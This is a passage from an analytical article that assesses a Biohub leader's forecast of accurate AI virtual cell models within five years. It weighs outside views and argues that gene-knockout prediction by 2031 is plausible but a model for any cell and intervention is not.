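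### Accurate models within five years?

Rives's five-year forecast is for work that he said would normally take decades. He is trying to raise more money for the programme, which is a reason to look for other opinions.

Few outsiders seem to have commented on the date itself. According to 科技日报, Jin Xin of BGI thinks that designing experiments around what models need, and then using the models to guide new experiments, could change how companies develop drugs. The newspaper cautioned that more data don't necessarily bring better predictions. Arc Institute, which is enthusiastic about virtual cells, said before the 2026 contest that it would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone reached an AlphaFold-like breakthrough that year, but gave no date of its own.

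Whether Rives is right depends heavily on what he means by "accurate". Biohub doesn't appear to have set a target. It could set one using the tests that its *Accelerating AI in biology with community-driven benchmarks* describes, which include predicting perturbations and have several measures for each task.

A modest version of the forecast looks achievable. By 2031, a model might predict the effect of switching off a single gene in a common cell line nearly as well as a repeat experiment would. The best team's predictions are already part of the way to that accuracy, public data are growing quickly, and for most genes the model will be able to use results from other cells.

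A model for any cell and any intervention, as NIH described, looks much less likely by then. It would have to work for new drugs, for combinations and for cells inside a patient, where laboratories can collect few examples for training or testing it. The first dataset isn't due until about October 2027, which leaves four years to find the slope of the scaling law, measure the right cells and correct the early models' errors. Cheaper sequencing and better learning methods could speed this up considerably, but today's results give little reason to expect that measuring more cells would be enough on its own.
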